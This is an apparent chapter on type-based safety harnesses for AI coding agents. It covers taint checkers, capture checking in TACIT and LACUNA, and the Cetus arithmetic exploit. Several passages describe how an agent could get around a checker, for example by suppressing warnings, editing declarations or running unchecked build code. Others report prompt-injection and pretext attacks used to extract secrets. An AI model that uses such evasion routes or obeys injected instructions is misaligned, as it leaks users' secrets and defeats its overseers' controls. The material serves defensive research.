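record Sudoku where
  grid               : 9 by 9 cells
  noDuplicatesInRows : a proof about grid
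  ...
```

They planned to enter the number and then test the result, but a grid with a wrong number in it could not have the type `Sudoku`. Most ended up with a plain grid and a separate function to test it. Students who had just finished a two-week introduction used almost none of the language's dependent types and completed more of the program in the time available.

The shop could run into the same difficulty. If every `Refund` contains a proof that its amount is within the limit, the staff cannot record a customer's excessive claim, even to refuse it. They need a second type, `Claim`, without the proof. Programmers who discover this need late have to repair every affected part of the program by hand, which Backx and colleagues' participants disliked.

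### A correct proof about the wrong condition

All these types can guarantee that an amount has passed a check, but not that the developer chose the right check. With an abstract type, the developer has to trust whatever test the private module performs. Refinement types reduce the need for this trust. In an example from Rindisbacher and colleagues, a range must have an end greater than its start. If the function that creates ranges tests for "greater than or equal" by mistake, Flux can report an error because someone has stated the intended condition separately from the test.

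The stated condition can still be too weak, as in Meijer's file-deletion example. One participant in Gamboa and colleagues' study specified the removal of one item from a queue by requiring only that the queue become shorter. An experienced user once added a definition that introduced an impossible assumption, and every property in the program then passed, because anything follows from a contradiction. A model that writes code against such a specification gets no error message to help it correct the code.

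### The theft from Cetus

On 22 May 2025 an attacker robbed Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain. The Block's *Sui DEX Cetus says overlooked flaw in open-source library* puts the loss at $223 million. The exchange's programs are written in Move, a language that protects money by letting developers forbid programs to copy or discard values of a given type. Zellic's *The Billion Dollar Move Bug* explains that this also secures flash loans, which anyone can take out without collateral if they repay within the same transaction. The borrower receives a value that represents the debt and can get rid of it only by repaying. Before a Move program can run, a verifier checks its compiled code for ways around these protections.

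The theft did not involve copying money. A user who deposits tokens in one of Cetus's pools receives a share, whose size the program records as a number L, the liquidity. Dedaub's *$200M Cetus AMM Hack*, a technical post-mortem, traces the loss to the function that calculates the deposit for a given L. With p₀ and p₁ as the square roots of two prices, the formula is:

```
deposit = L × (p₁ − p₀) × 2⁶⁴ / (p₀ × p₁)
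```

The program multiplies a number by 2⁶⁴ by shifting its bits 64 places to the left. The number can hold 256 bits, so the result fits only if the number was below 2¹⁹² before the shift. Otherwise the leading bits are lost. Move stops a program when an addition or multiplication overflows, but not when a left shift does, so Cetus used a helper function, `checked_shlw`, that was supposed to detect numbers that were too large. The function's limit was 2²⁵⁶ − 2¹⁹² instead of 2¹⁹², so almost every oversized number passed.

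The attacker took out a flash loan, then chose an L of about 2¹¹³ and prices that made the difference p₁ − p₀ about 2⁷⁹. The product of L and this difference was slightly more than 2¹⁹². The shift removed the leading digit and left a small remainder, so the required deposit was a single unit of the token. The attacker paid it, received a very large share, withdrew the pool's tokens and repaid the loan.

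The property that failed was arithmetical: the deposit must match the formula. No type in the code that Dedaub prints expresses it. The helper has this signature:

```
checked_shlw(n: u256): (u256, bool)
```

The function takes any number up to 256 bits long and returns another, along with a true-or-false flag for overflow. The type doesn't connect the flag to the size of `n`.

An abstract type would not have helped. Had the developers created a type `SafelyShifted` that only this helper could produce, it would have certified that a number had passed the faulty check. A refinement type could have exposed the error:

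```
checked_shlw : n:u256 -> {(r, over) | over || r == n * 2^64}
```

This requires the helper either to report an overflow or to return exactly n × 2⁶⁴, calculated with no limit on integer size. For n = 2¹⁹² the faulty helper returns 0 and reports no overflow, so a sound checker must reject it, provided the solver can handle the arithmetic. But a developer might have copied the condition from the code, requiring only that `n` be no greater than 2²⁵⁶ − 2¹⁹² whenever the helper reports no overflow. The faulty helper satisfies that condition, so the check would not have prevented the theft.

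Move developers can write such conditions in a separate specification language. Zellic's *Formal Verification*, an audit of another Move exchange, shows specifications for the exchange's arithmetic functions and recommends improving the specification for an addition that may overflow.

The rule that Cetus broke was already known. In early 2023 the auditing firm OtterSec examined an earlier version of the code, written for a different blockchain, and warned that the shift could lose digits. It recommended a shift that checks for overflow, and the developers added one. They introduced the wrong limit when they moved the code to Sui a few months later. OtterSec and a second firm, MoveBit, audited the new version without finding the error, and a review by Zellic in April 2025 found nothing serious. Dedaub suggests that the arithmetic library may have been outside the scope of the audits. According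 to ChainCatcher, the repair set the limit to 2¹⁹² and changed the comparison from "greater than" to "greater than or equal to", because 2¹⁹² itself is too large.

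## How do pluggable checks add a rule to an existing language?

A developer who designs an interface from scratch can build its rules into the types. But if a large Java program already stores every address as an ordinary `String`, giving addresses their own type would mean changing all the code that handles them. A pluggable check needs a smaller change, in which the developer adds labels to the existing types and a compiler plug-in enforces a rule about the labels. The labels don't change how the program runs.

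### Types that do not affect how a program runs

*Pluggable Type Systems* (Bracha, 2004) defines an optional type system as one that has no effect on how programs run and that the language's syntax does not force anyone to use. The first condition is much harder to meet, and Java's types fail it. A Java class can contain both `draw(Cowboy)` and `draw(Shape)`, and the declared type of the argument determines which one runs, so the program would be ambiguous without the types.

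If types don't affect how a program runs, one program can have several type systems at once, perhaps one for information flow and another for units of measurement. Developers can change each one without changing the language, and adding a stricter one cannot break a working program. Bracha suggested attaching the types as annotations, labels in the source code that other tools can read, but thought a robust system was still a long way off.

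Four years later, *Practical pluggable types for Java* (Papi, Ali and colleagues, 2008) introduced the Checker Framework, a toolkit for building such plug-ins. Java has since adopted the syntax the framework needs. *Pluggable type systems reconsidered* (Ernst, 2018) reported more than 40 type systems built with the framework and listed Amazon, Google and Uber among its users.

### Tracking addresses with two labels

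One of the framework's plug-ins, the Tainting Checker, has two main labels, `@Tainted` and `@Untainted`. Programmers often use them to keep text from strangers out of database commands. The labels have very little built-in meaning, however, and the Checker Framework's *Tainting Checker*, a chapter of the manual, lists secrecy as another use. For the shop's rule that no address reaches another customer, `@Tainted` can mean "may contain an address" and `@Untainted` "safe to send". The developer labels the function that supplies addresses and the one that sends text:

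```
@Tainted String addressOf(Customer c)
void message(Customer c, @Untainted String text)
```

The labels have an order. Every `@Untainted String` also counts as a `@Tainted String`, because `@Tainted` says only that the text may be secret. Safe text can therefore go anywhere, while possibly secret text can go only where the declaration allows it. The checker applies this rule to every assignment, argument and returned value:

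```
message(customer, "We have refunded your postage.");      // accepted
message(customer, addressOf(neighbour));                  // rejected
message(customer, "It went to " + addressOf(neighbour));  // rejected
```

The error message gives the label the checker found and the one it required. In a demonstration by the Checker Framework's developers, the message points to the line of a blog program that puts unchecked text into a database query.

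The checker examines one function at a time and relies on the declared types of the others, so a function that overrides another must conform to the original's declared types. If a class declares that a function returns `@Untainted` text, a subclass cannot override it with a version that returns `@Tainted` text.

Within a function, the checker follows the order in which things happen:

```
String text = addressOf(neighbour);
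text = "Thank you.";
message(customer, text);                                  // accepted
```

After the second line, `text` counts as `@Untainted` until the next assignment. A run-time test can change a label in the same way. For example, another plug-in in the framework tracks which strings are valid search patterns. If a program tests a string with `isRegex` and stops when the test fails, the checker treats the string as a valid pattern from then on.

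Defaults reduce the number of labels a developer has to write. Text written directly in the program is `@Untainted`, the checker infers the labels of local variables, and other unlabelled strings are `@Tainted`. This last default is cautious about incoming text, because a source the developer forgets to label is treated as secret, but it is not cautious about outgoing text. If the developer later adds `sendSms(Customer c, String text)` and forgets to label `text`, the parameter is `@Tainted`, so the function accepts addresses and the checker raises no warning.

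Compiled libraries have no source code to label, so the developer writes labels for them in a separate file, which the checker accepts without verifying. The checker also can't verify a function that deliberately makes secret text safe, such as one that reduces an address to its country. It would reject the body of that function, so the developer switches off the warning with `@SuppressWarnings("tainting")`, and somebody should review each use.

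Two labels cannot express the shop's rule exactly because they do not distinguish one customer's address from another's. The checker therefore also stops the shop from confirming a customer's address to that customer.

### Writing a new checker

The smallest useful checker only declares a label and its place in the order. This example comes from the Checker Framework's *How to create a new checker*:

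```
@SubtypeOf(Unqualified.class)
public @interface Encrypted {}
```

This is complete with five import lines and two lines of settings. If a program declares `send(@Encrypted String text)`, the checker rejects any call that passes a string without the `@Encrypted` label.

Papi and colleagues describe a larger checker as having up to four parts. The checker's author defines the labels and their order, and specifies which expressions get a label automatically. The author can also forbid particular operations, such as using a value that may be null, and must connect the checker to the compiler. The framework supplies the rule about assignments.

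The framework's developers recommend writing the user manual before any code, then applying the planned rules by hand to a few programs. The next step is to write small test programs and mark the lines that the checker should reject.

### Defects found and labels needed

*Building and Using Pluggable Type-Checkers* (Dietl, Dietzel and colleagues, 2011) reports running five checkers on about 2 million lines of Java. This table lists one program for each checker and the checker's size in lines of code, excluding comments and blank lines.

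| Rule | Checker size | Program checked | Labels written | Errors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every message key has a message | 40 | Checker Framework (31,000 lines) | 11 | 8 | 2 |
| Class names are in the right format | 131 | Part of Java's own library (231,000 lines) | 103 | 14 | 26 |
| Constants from different sets do not mix | 299 | Swing (610,000 lines) | 879 | 2 | 32 |
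| Equality tests compare the right thing | 519 | Lucene (479,000 lines) | 167 | 24 | 80 |
| No program uses a null value | 2,556 | Google Collections (78,000 lines) | 936 | 163 | 362 |

The team wrote about 2.6 labels per 1,000 lines across all 11 programs, but the null checker needed about 12 or 13. The checkers found at least 500 errors and raised 940 false alarms, which the team suppressed. Only 9 of the 163 errors in Google Collections caused a failure that the team could reproduce, and most of the rest were documentation mistakes that might cause failures later.

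One of the errors was in JabRef, a program for managing references. A programmer created a progress bar by passing the constant `HORIZONTAL` where the function expected a minimum value. The program worked only because `HORIZONTAL` happens to equal zero. Java's ordinary types could not detect the mistake because the constant and the minimum value are both whole numbers.

The framework's developers ran these tests themselves, and they counted labels but did not record how long the work took. They also watched 28 first-year students use the null checker on course projects. The students benefited quickly, although they did not use every feature well.

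### Who checks the checker?

The Tainting Checker can enforce its rule perfectly and still let an address leak. Here is a Java version of the earlier script that reveals a neighbour's country:

```
String reply = "We have refunded your postage.";
if (addressOf(neighbour).endsWith("France"))
    reply = "Your postage is refunded.";
message(customer, reply);
```

Both sentences appear directly in the program, so `reply` is `@Untainted` and the checker accepts the script. The Tainting Checker follows only the text, while the flow type system that Sabelfeld and Myers describe also tracks what a branch reveals. Most practical tools also ignore what a branch reveals, according to *Practical Type-Based Taint Checking and Inference (Extended Version)* by Karimipour, Das and colleagues (2025).

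A label that looks right can also open a hole. Java's `append` function adds text to a buffer. A developer might reason that the result is as secret as what went in, and use a label that the framework provides for this purpose:

```
@PolyTainted StringBuffer append(@PolyTainted StringBuffer this,
                                 @PolyTainted String extra)
```

Suppose `reply` is an `@Untainted` buffer and a script calls `reply.append(addressOf(neighbour))`. The checker infers `@Tainted` as the one label that fits both inputs and accepts the call. It marks the returned value as `@Tainted`, but `append` has also changed `reply` itself, which now contains the address and is still labelled `@Untainted`. The Checker Framework manual (2025) includes this example as a warning and shows how to label the class correctly.

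Chin, Markstrum and Millstein, in *Semantic Type Qualifiers* (2005), proposed a way to catch bad rules before anyone uses them. The author of a label also states what it means, and an automatic theorem prover checks the rules against that meaning. Their system worked on C programs. A label for amounts above zero might look like this, in simplified notation:

```
pos(e)    if e is a constant greater than 0
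pos(e)    if e is a * b, where pos(a) and pos(b)
meaning:  the value of e is greater than 0
```

For the second rule, the prover must show that the product of two positive numbers is positive. If the author had typed a minus sign instead of a multiplication sign, the proof would fail, since 2 − 5 is negative. One proof covers every program that uses the label.

Such a proof also depends on the arithmetic the prover assumes. The rule holds for integers of unlimited size, but with fixed-size integers, the product of two large positive numbers can overflow and come out negative. The theft from Cetus exploited a similar loss of digits.

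`@Untainted` is harder to treat this way. An address and a harmless sentence can be the same string, so a condition on the string alone can't express where it came from. The meaning of `@Untainted` has to be a statement about the whole program, such as noninterference.

### Proving a new interface safe after the language is finished

Rust's type rules are too strict for some useful library code, such as a lock that lets several threads take turns changing one value. Library authors therefore write parts of this code in `unsafe` blocks, which allow operations that the compiler cannot check for safety. A conventional proof that a type system is sound covers only code that follows the typing rules, so it excludes these libraries.

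*RustBelt* (Jung, Jourdan, Krebbers and Dreyer, 2018) accounts for library code that breaks the typing rules by defining types through behaviour. For each type, it states which values belong to the type and what code may safely do with them. A library function is sound if, given any inputs that belong to its declared types, it behaves safely and returns a value that belongs to its declared result type. Once a library's author has proved this for its functions, any program that uses the library and passes the ordinary type check is safe.

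The team wrote its proofs in the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq, for a simplified model of Rust. The proofs covered several types from the standard library, including locks. The work also revealed that the library's declared types let threads share access to a locked value in cases where this was unsafe.

RustBelt's guarantee concerns memory and threads, but the shop's developer could use the same method for refunds. The previous section's type `OwnOrder[S]` would mean that the order belongs to the customer in session `S`. The developer would have to prove that the few functions in the private module conform to this meaning. Scripts written later would need only an ordinary type check, and the language's designers would not have to know about refunds.

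### Who writes the labels?

Bracha wanted to leave writing types to separate tools that programmers could use or ignore. These tools would not have to be sound and could even guess a type from a variable's name.

Siddiqui and Kellogg (2024), in *Inferring Pluggable Types with Machine Learning*, trained models to predict where Java programmers had labelled a value as possibly null. Their best model found 89% of the human-written labels, and 60% of its predictions were correct. It needed about 16,000 labelled classes to perform well. They chose null values because no other label has as many examples. A new rule specific to one company would have no examples to train on. Current coding agents depend much less on labelled examples, since they can read a checker's manual and run the checker themselves.

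TaintTyper, which Karimipour and colleagues built on the Checker Framework, searches for labels without training. People first label the sources of untrusted text and the places it must not reach. The tool then tries further labels, reruns the checker and keeps those that reduce the total number of warnings. Suppose a function `notify(String t)` passes `t` to `message`. Labelling `t` as `@Untainted` removes the warning inside `notify`. But if two other functions pass addresses to `notify`, two new warnings appear, and the tool drops the label.

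TaintTyper wrote 1,534 labels across seven open-source programs, between 2.5 and 14.4 per 1,000 lines of code. Two of the researchers labelled the same programs by hand and wrote 1,530. TaintTyper's search for labels took between 8 minutes and almost six hours, but a developer has to run it only once. After that, checking a whole program took 12 to 69 seconds, 3 to 23 times faster than CodeQL, a widely used security tool.

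The researchers had no complete list of the real problems in these programs, so they pooled the findings of three tools. TaintTyper found all 93 problems in the pool, while CodeQL found 11% to 89% of those in each program. Depending on the program, 50% to 100% of TaintTyper's warnings were correct.

TaintTyper avoids many false alarms by being less strict about libraries. The standard Tainting Checker treats any text from an unlabelled library function as `@Tainted`. TaintTyper does so only if the program passed something `@Tainted` into that call. When the researchers switched off this and their other improvements to the checker, it reported 3 to 10.5 times as many errors. The price is that TaintTyper is not sound:

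```
holder.set(addressOf(neighbour));
message(customer, holder.get());
```

If `holder` comes from an unlabelled library, TaintTyper may not connect the two calls, and the code can then send the address. On two collections of older test programs with known problems, TaintTyper missed 1 of 137 problems in one and 15 of 745 in the other after it had inferred labels. Library calls with side effects caused these misses. Karimipour and colleagues compare their tool with an earlier checker for Android apps in military use, which aimed for soundness and needed 60 labels per 1,000 lines of code.

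Labels inferred from a program may also copy its mistakes. The Checker Framework's own inference tool uses the calls to a function to infer what the function accepts. If one call passes null by mistake, the tool infers that null is allowed. TaintTyper is less prone to this problem because people state the rule and the tool only fills in the labels between the sources and the forbidden destinations.

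An AI model could safely do the same part of the work. The Checker Framework's developers say that the checker verifies all the other labels if people label the sources and destinations correctly. A bad guess in the middle of the program then leads to a warning. A wrong label on `message` or in a library file may produce no warning, and a mistake next to a suppressed warning won't produce one either, so someone the shop trusts has to review those labels and suppressions. A model could also write a whole checker. The one for `@Encrypted` is short enough for a person to read, but the `append` example shows that even a one-line declaration can need expert review.

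### Optional checks and untrusted code

An optional check suits programmers who want to find their own mistakes. It gives no protection against an author who wants to get around it:

```
@SuppressWarnings("tainting")
void reply(Customer customer, Customer neighbour) {
    message(customer, addressOf(neighbour));
}
```

The first line switches off the warning for the whole function. An agent under an attacker's control could also compile the program without the plug-in, exclude its own file from the check, or delete `@Untainted` from the declaration of `message`. It could also write a program that generates more code as it runs, which the checker would not analyze.

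An agent that means no harm may still suppress a warning because that is the quickest way to remove it. The Checker Framework's developers advise people to label their code from its documentation before running the checker, because people who start from the warnings tend to make whatever changes satisfy the checker, even ones that contradict the documentation. An agent that repairs code in response to error messages works in the order they advise against. Dietl and colleagues suppressed about one warning per 2,300 lines, so a much higher rate in an agent's code would be a reason to look more closely.

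To make the check compulsory, a typed harness has to run the checker itself, with settings the agent cannot change, and refuse any script that produces a warning. It also has to reject scripts that contain `@SuppressWarnings` and keep the interface's declarations and library labels where the agent cannot edit them. It has to block run-time code generation, calls into code written in other languages, and reflection (the Java feature that looks up functions by name while a program runs). Scala's safe mode builds similar restrictions into the language. By default, the Checker Framework is deliberately unsound in a few places to avoid false alarms, so the harness has to select the strict setting for each. TaintTyper's gap with `set` and `get` may be acceptable in a tool for honest programmers, who rarely trigger it by accident, but an attacker would look for it.

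False alarms matter more when scripts cannot suppress them. An agent can often rewrite its code to satisfy the checker, but Karimipour and colleagues counted 85 false alarms that no label could remove under the older checking rules. Where a task needs an exception, such as turning an address into a country, the developer can put it in the interface as a function. The function still bypasses the rule, but a script that calls it cannot change what it does.

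Bracha thought that compulsory type systems make software less secure. Other parts of a system rely on the checker, and real checkers have bugs, so when one fails there may be no other protection. Bracha preferred protections simple enough to work without a type checker. The shop could add one by making `addressOf` return a sealed object that only the delivery service can open. A script that the checker wrongly accepted would then have no address to send. But harmless scripts could not read addresses either, so the developer would have to provide a function for each legitimate use, such as grouping parcels by street.

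## How can a compiler limit what an agent's code may touch?

An optional check like the ones for Java fails when the code's author can switch it off. TACIT, the typed harness that Odersky and colleagues built at the Swiss university EPFL, makes the check compulsory. The agent connects to TACIT as it would to any tool server and submits short programs in Scala. TACIT compiles them with settings the agent cannot change and runs only those that pass. The version of Scala it uses lacks the usual features for bypassing the language's checks. A running program can reach files, the network and other software only through TACIT's library of typed functions.

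### Types that list what a value can reach

TACIT relies on capture checking, an experimental feature of Scala 3. A type can carry a capture set, written `T^{x1, ..., xn}`, which lists the capabilities that values of the type may use. Suppose the shop's developer puts the outbox inside an object that formats messages:

```
val notifier: Notifier^{outbox} = Notifier(outbox)
```

Any code that holds `notifier` can send messages, and the capture set makes this visible to the compiler. A function that uses `notifier` gets a capture set in turn:

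```
(text: String) => notifier.send(text)      // String ->{notifier} Unit
```

`Unit` means the function returns no useful value. Wrapping a capability in another object or function doesn't hide it, because the new value's type will list it. The compiler works out most of these capability sets without help from the programmer.

In Scala, a bare arrow, as in `String -> String`, marks a pure function, which has an empty capture set. A function of type `String => String` may use any capability. The compiler accepts a pure function where the program expects one that may send messages, but not the reverse.

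Capture sets can cause false alarms, since a function that mentions `outbox` doesn't count as pure even if it never sends anything.

### Secrets that only pure functions can read

When a script reads a file that the developer has marked as secret, it gets a `Classified[String]` instead of ordinary text. This wrapper has no function that hands the text to the agent's code. Its main function is `map`:

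```
trait Classified[T]:
  def map[U](f: T -> U): Classified[U]
```

`map` applies a function to the contents and wraps the result again. The arrow in `T -> U` is bare, so the function must be pure. Here are two attempts to use a secret key, the second close to one that an agent wrote in the team's tests:

```
val key = readClassified("/secrets/api-keys/github.txt")
key.map(k => k.trim)                             // accepted
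key.map(k => println(s"GitHub API Key: $k"))     // rejected
```

For the accepted line, the compiler checks everything the function mentions and finds only its argument `k` and `trim`, which removes spaces and needs no capability. The function therefore has type `String -> String`, as `map` requires, and the result is another `Classified[String]`.

In the rejected line, `println` needs a capability for output. The compiler passes this capability automatically, so the script doesn't have to write it out, but the compiler still records it in the function's type, `String ->{io} Unit`, where `io` is the output capability. Since `map` allows only an empty capture set, the compiler reports that the capability "cannot flow into capture set {}" and sends the message back to the agent. If both lines are in one script, neither runs.

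The wrapper also stops the leak that the Tainting Checker missed, in which the wording of a reply reveals a neighbour's country:

```
val reply = neighbourAddress.map(a =>
  if a.country == "France" then "Your postage is refunded."
  else "We have refunded your postage.")
message(customer, reply)                         // rejected
```

A script can test the country only inside `map`, and whatever it computes there stays wrapped. `reply` is therefore a `Classified[String]`, but `message` accepts only a `String`, so the script can't pass `reply` to it. Odersky and colleagues conclude that the wrapper guarantees noninterference, though they exclude channels such as timing.

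### Permissions that end with their block

TACIT lends out access to files for a limited stretch of code:

```
requestFileSystem("/shop/reports") {
  access("refunds.txt").read()
}
```

The block between the braces receives a file-system capability, which becomes invalid when the block ends. A script might try to keep it by returning a function that reads the file later:

```
val later = requestFileSystem("/shop/reports") {
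  () => access("refunds.txt").read()             // rejected
}
```

The returned function's capture set would have to include the file-system capability. But `later` is defined outside the block, where that capability has no name, so no valid type for `later` can include it. An agent in the tests made the same mistake when it returned a list of file handles from a block.

The library, not the compiler, checks which files the script opens, and it stops the script at run time if it asks for a path outside `/shop/reports`. Scripts request network access and permission to start other programs in the same way, with a list of hosts or commands. Each of these requests needs the output capability, so a function inside `map` can't open a file or a connection of its own.

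### Three requirements, and safe mode

Odersky and colleagues list three properties that a language needs for a harness of this kind:

- **Capability safety:** code cannot forge a capability or make one disappear from a type.
- **Capability completeness:** every effect that matters for safety requires a capability, except for effects that the system can contain at run time.
- **Local purity:** types can limit a particular computation to certain capabilities, or to none.

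The `map` function uses local purity directly, but it would protect nothing if a script could print without a capability or cast an impure function to a pure type.

Completeness also depends on how people set up the agent. Coding agents usually come with their own tools for running commands and editing files, which don't go through TACIT. The documentation from the team's laboratory, lampepfl's *TACIT*, recommends switching these tools off.

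Ordinary Scala lacks capability safety because programmers sometimes need to bypass the type system. Safe mode is a restricted version of the language for code that nobody has reviewed. Scala's *Safe Mode*, the reference page, lists six restrictions:

1. Scripts may not use unchecked casts or pattern matches, which could drop a capability from a type.
2. They may not use anything from `caps.unsafe`, a module that lets trusted code bypass capture checking.
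3. They may not use `@unchecked` annotations, which switch off individual checks.
4. They may not use reflection, which would hide function calls from the compiler.
5. The compiler must have capture checking switched on, including for changes to variables. Otherwise a function inside `map` could copy a secret into a variable outside it.
6. Scripts may use global objects only if those objects are themselves safe.

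Library authors can exempt their own code from these restrictions with the label `@assumeSafe`, but they must then verify its safety themselves. In the reference page's example, an object called `CheckedMailer` shows the user each email and asks for confirmation before it calls the real mail program. Scripts can call `CheckedMailer` but not the mail program. *Safe Scala*, an introduction by VirtusLab, a company that helps maintain the language, points out that scripts can't use the label either.

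Safe mode allows exceptions, even though an error message can contain a secret. Almost any operation can fail, for example by dividing by zero or running out of memory, and requiring a capability for each would make the language unusable. The harness catches exceptions at run time and can wrap them like other secrets, but this can hide failures. In one set of tests, an exception inside `map` produced no visible error, so the script appeared to succeed while the user received nothing. The team had to instruct agents to return a message such as "No matching file found" instead.

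Machine-checked proofs exist for the core of capture checking, but Odersky and colleagues say that the compiler's safe mode needs a further proof. TACIT did not use safe mode at first. According to lampepfl, a separate program searched each script for forbidden patterns instead. Such a search misses any pattern its author forgot to list, while safe mode blocks any global object that nobody has approved. Glama's *TACIT*, a later copy of the documentation hosted in a directory of agent tools, lists safe mode as on by default.

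### Who gets to see the text

The model behind the agent usually runs on another company's servers, so a secret leaks as soon as it enters the model's input. But the user may need to see it. TACIT therefore sends printed output to the model and the user separately. If a script prints a wrapped summary of a contract, the model receives `Classified(****)`, while the user's terminal shows the summary. The wrapper also persists between turns, so if the user then asks how long the summary is, the agent can compute and print the length without learning it.

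Many tasks require something to understand the secret text, which a simple function can't do. For these, TACIT offers a second, trusted model, following the known pattern of separating the model that plans from the one that reads sensitive data:

```
chat(message: Classified[String]): Classified[String]
```

The agent can have this model summarize a contract and save the summary to a secret file without seeing either text.

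`chat` requires no capability, so the compiler accepts it even inside `map`. This is safe only if the model's server doesn't store the text or pass it on, and the compiler cannot check that. TACIT works with any service that uses OpenAI's interface, and the developer chooses one by setting its address. If that address belongs to an untrusted provider, every secret in a `chat` call goes there, and the compiler reports no error.

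### How TACIT did in tests

For the main safety test, an agent worked on a sample software project with a folder of access keys, a database and confidential documents. The team paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 attacks that hid hostile instructions in notes or code comments. Some attacks imitated system messages or claimed that the secrets were only test data, and some supplied ready-made Scala code for reading them. In 11 further trials, the user asked for the secrets openly or under a pretext such as an emergency change of passwords. The team ran all 131 trials twice for each model, once with the wrapper and once with the secrets as plain text.

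| Model | Secrets | Trials without a leak | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Wrapped | 100% | 99.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Plain text | 98.5% | 83.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Wrapped | 100% | 90.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Plain text | 91.6% | 88.3% |

With plain text, Sonnet resisted every hidden instruction but leaked secrets in two trials with a pretext. MiniMax leaked them in three trials with hidden instructions and in 8 of the 11 where the user asked. The attacks tried to persuade the model, and none of those described tried to exploit a bug in the compiler or the library. The perfect scores therefore confirm that the wrapper works as designed, but are little evidence of how it would hold up against someone looking for such bugs. Sonnet's lower completion rate with plain text may be an artefact, because the model often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user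 about an attack.

The team also adapted AgentDojo, a standard test of whether agents follow hidden instructions, with tasks in banking, office work, Slack and travel. Across two models and about 1,900 trials, one attack succeeded. The user had asked for a room in one hotel, whose reviews contained the attacker's recommendation for another. The agent booked the right hotel but included the recommendation when it quoted the reviews to the user. AgentDojo counts this as a successful attack, although TACIT's rules allow public reviews to reach the user. Odersky and colleagues give no results for the same models without protection, so the test does not show how many attacks the types stopped.

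In this version, the agents received emails, files, messages and reviews only in wrapped form, and they completed 40% to 69% of the tasks, depending on the model and domain. VirtusLab warns that marking too much data as secret makes an agent much less useful. An agent that can't read a message can't use its contents to decide what to do next, unless the developer provides another way.

Writing typed programs did not in itself make the agents worse. On two customer-service domains of τ²-bench, three models solved 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points more tasks with TACIT than with ordinary tool calls. On the 300 real software bugs in SWE-bench Lite, MiniMax solved 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% without it. The team suggests that typed results and error messages helped in customer service, while bug fixing relies more on shell commands, which are awkward to express through the library.

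Between 0.3% and 7.9% of the programs in the τ²-bench runs needed a retry, and those that did needed fewer than 1.4 retries on average. The common errors were coding mistakes unrelated to safety, such as failing to handle a value that might be missing or writing `$50` in a message where Scala requires `$$50`.

These customer-service tests show that models can write Scala against a typed interface, but the interface itself was permissive. The airline's version included these two functions:

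```
def getReservationDetails(reservationId: String): Reservation
def cancelReservation(reservationId: String): Reservation
```

The signatures differ only in name, and nothing in them limits a script to the customer's own reservations.

### What TACIT does not try to prevent

Odersky and colleagues exclude three kinds of failure from what TACIT is meant to prevent. One is incorrect work, so a script may harmlessly compute the wrong answer or refund the wrong one of a customer's orders. Another is leaks through timing, since a function inside `map` can take longer for some secrets than for others.

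It also does not control other programs that a script starts. The team advises allowing only specific safe commands and gives `git diff` and `sbt` as examples. But `sbt`, the usual build tool for Scala projects, runs Scala code from the project's build file. An agent that can edit this file and start `sbt` can run code that safe mode never checked, so the developer should also sandbox the whole harness. A sandbox alone would not be enough, because it cannot prevent a leak made up of permitted steps.

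The later documentation adds that the wrapper protects confidentiality but not integrity. A script can wrap any text of its own and write it to a secret file, such as the list of keys that let people log in to the machine. A setting blocks such writes, but it is off by default.

### Filling typed gaps while the program runs

In TACIT, the agent's model is outside the program and submits one script after another. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, puts the request to the model inside the program. The call `agent[T](task)` marks a gap in the code. `task` describes in ordinary language what the code that fills the gap should do, and `T` is the type of value the program needs there.

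When execution reaches the gap, LACUNA sends the model the task, the expected type, the surrounding code and a list of the variables it can use. LACUNA inserts the Scala code the model returns into the surrounding code, compiles the result under the same rules as the original program, and runs the new part only if compilation succeeds. Otherwise, LACUNA sends the model the error messages and the model tries again. After a set number of failures, the call raises an exception, which the program can handle.

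Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with an account balance:

```
var balance: Int = 100
agent[Int]("subtract 50 and return the new balance")
```

Suppose the model fills the gap with these two lines:

```
balance -= 50
s"remaining: $balance"
```

The program needs a whole number, but the last line produces text. The compiler rejects both lines together, so the subtraction never happens and the balance stays at 100. In a language that finds such errors only while the program is running, such as Python, the program would subtract 50 before the wrong result was detected, and a second attempt might subtract another 50.

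This all-or-nothing guarantee covers only code that the compiler rejects. If the code compiles but the payment server fails after the first of two refunds, the first refund is not reversed.

The code in a gap can use only what is visible at that point, so a developer can restrict it by choosing where to put the call:

```
def draftReply(order: Order): String =
  agent("write a reply about this order")
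```

If the outbox is a local variable elsewhere in the program, the code that fills this gap can't reach it. Gaps also make the secret wrapper more flexible. In TACIT, the agent has to write the function for `map` without any information about the secret. With LACUNA, that function can contain a gap, which a trusted local model fills at run time with access to the secret. The compiler still requires the function to be pure.

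### What LACUNA's tests showed

Zhao and colleagues first ran about 400 small cases without a model, and the compiler accepted or rejected the code as intended in all of them. They then tested small, cheap models on BrowseComp-Plus, which has 830 difficult research questions and a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, answered 27.1% of the questions correctly. The compiler rejected 8.6% of its code, which led to an average of 0.7 retries per question. Zhao and colleagues say that the checks did not reduce accuracy, but they only compared models with each other and did not compare LACUNA with an ordinary agent.

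Zhao and colleagues compared LACUNA with ordinary tool calls on τ²-bench, and LACUNA did worse. DeepSeek solved 76.0% of 392 tasks with LACUNA and 90.0% without it, although Zhao and colleagues describe the two as on par. The gap was widest in retail, where DeepSeek solved 58.8% with LACUNA and 80.9% without it, and the compiler rejected 22.4% of its code. A weaker model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, solved 29.1% of all tasks with LACUNA and 33.2% without it. The compiler rejected only 3.2% of Gemini's code in retail but 89% in telecoms, so most of its turns in telecoms achieved nothing.

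TACIT had slightly improved results on the same benchmark. But the two teams tested different models, and LACUNA's ran with reasoning switched off and only one attempt per task, so the results don't show which design is easier for a model to use. They do suggest that a strict compiler reduces performance only a little when the model writes good Scala, but a great deal when it doesn't.

On the adapted AgentDojo tasks, eight of about 1,900 attacks against LACUNA succeeded. Zhao and colleagues do not explain each case, but they point out that types can't stop an attacker who persuades the model to misuse a capability the task needs. For example, types can't stop an agent with permission to send Slack messages from sending the wrong one.

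### What a developer can add, and what the compiler fixes

A developer can add a tool without changing the compiler or, in most cases, TACIT's server. For refunds, the library would need something like this:

```
class RefundDesk private[library] () extends caps.SharedCapability
def refund(order: Order, amount: Money)(using RefundDesk): Receipt
```

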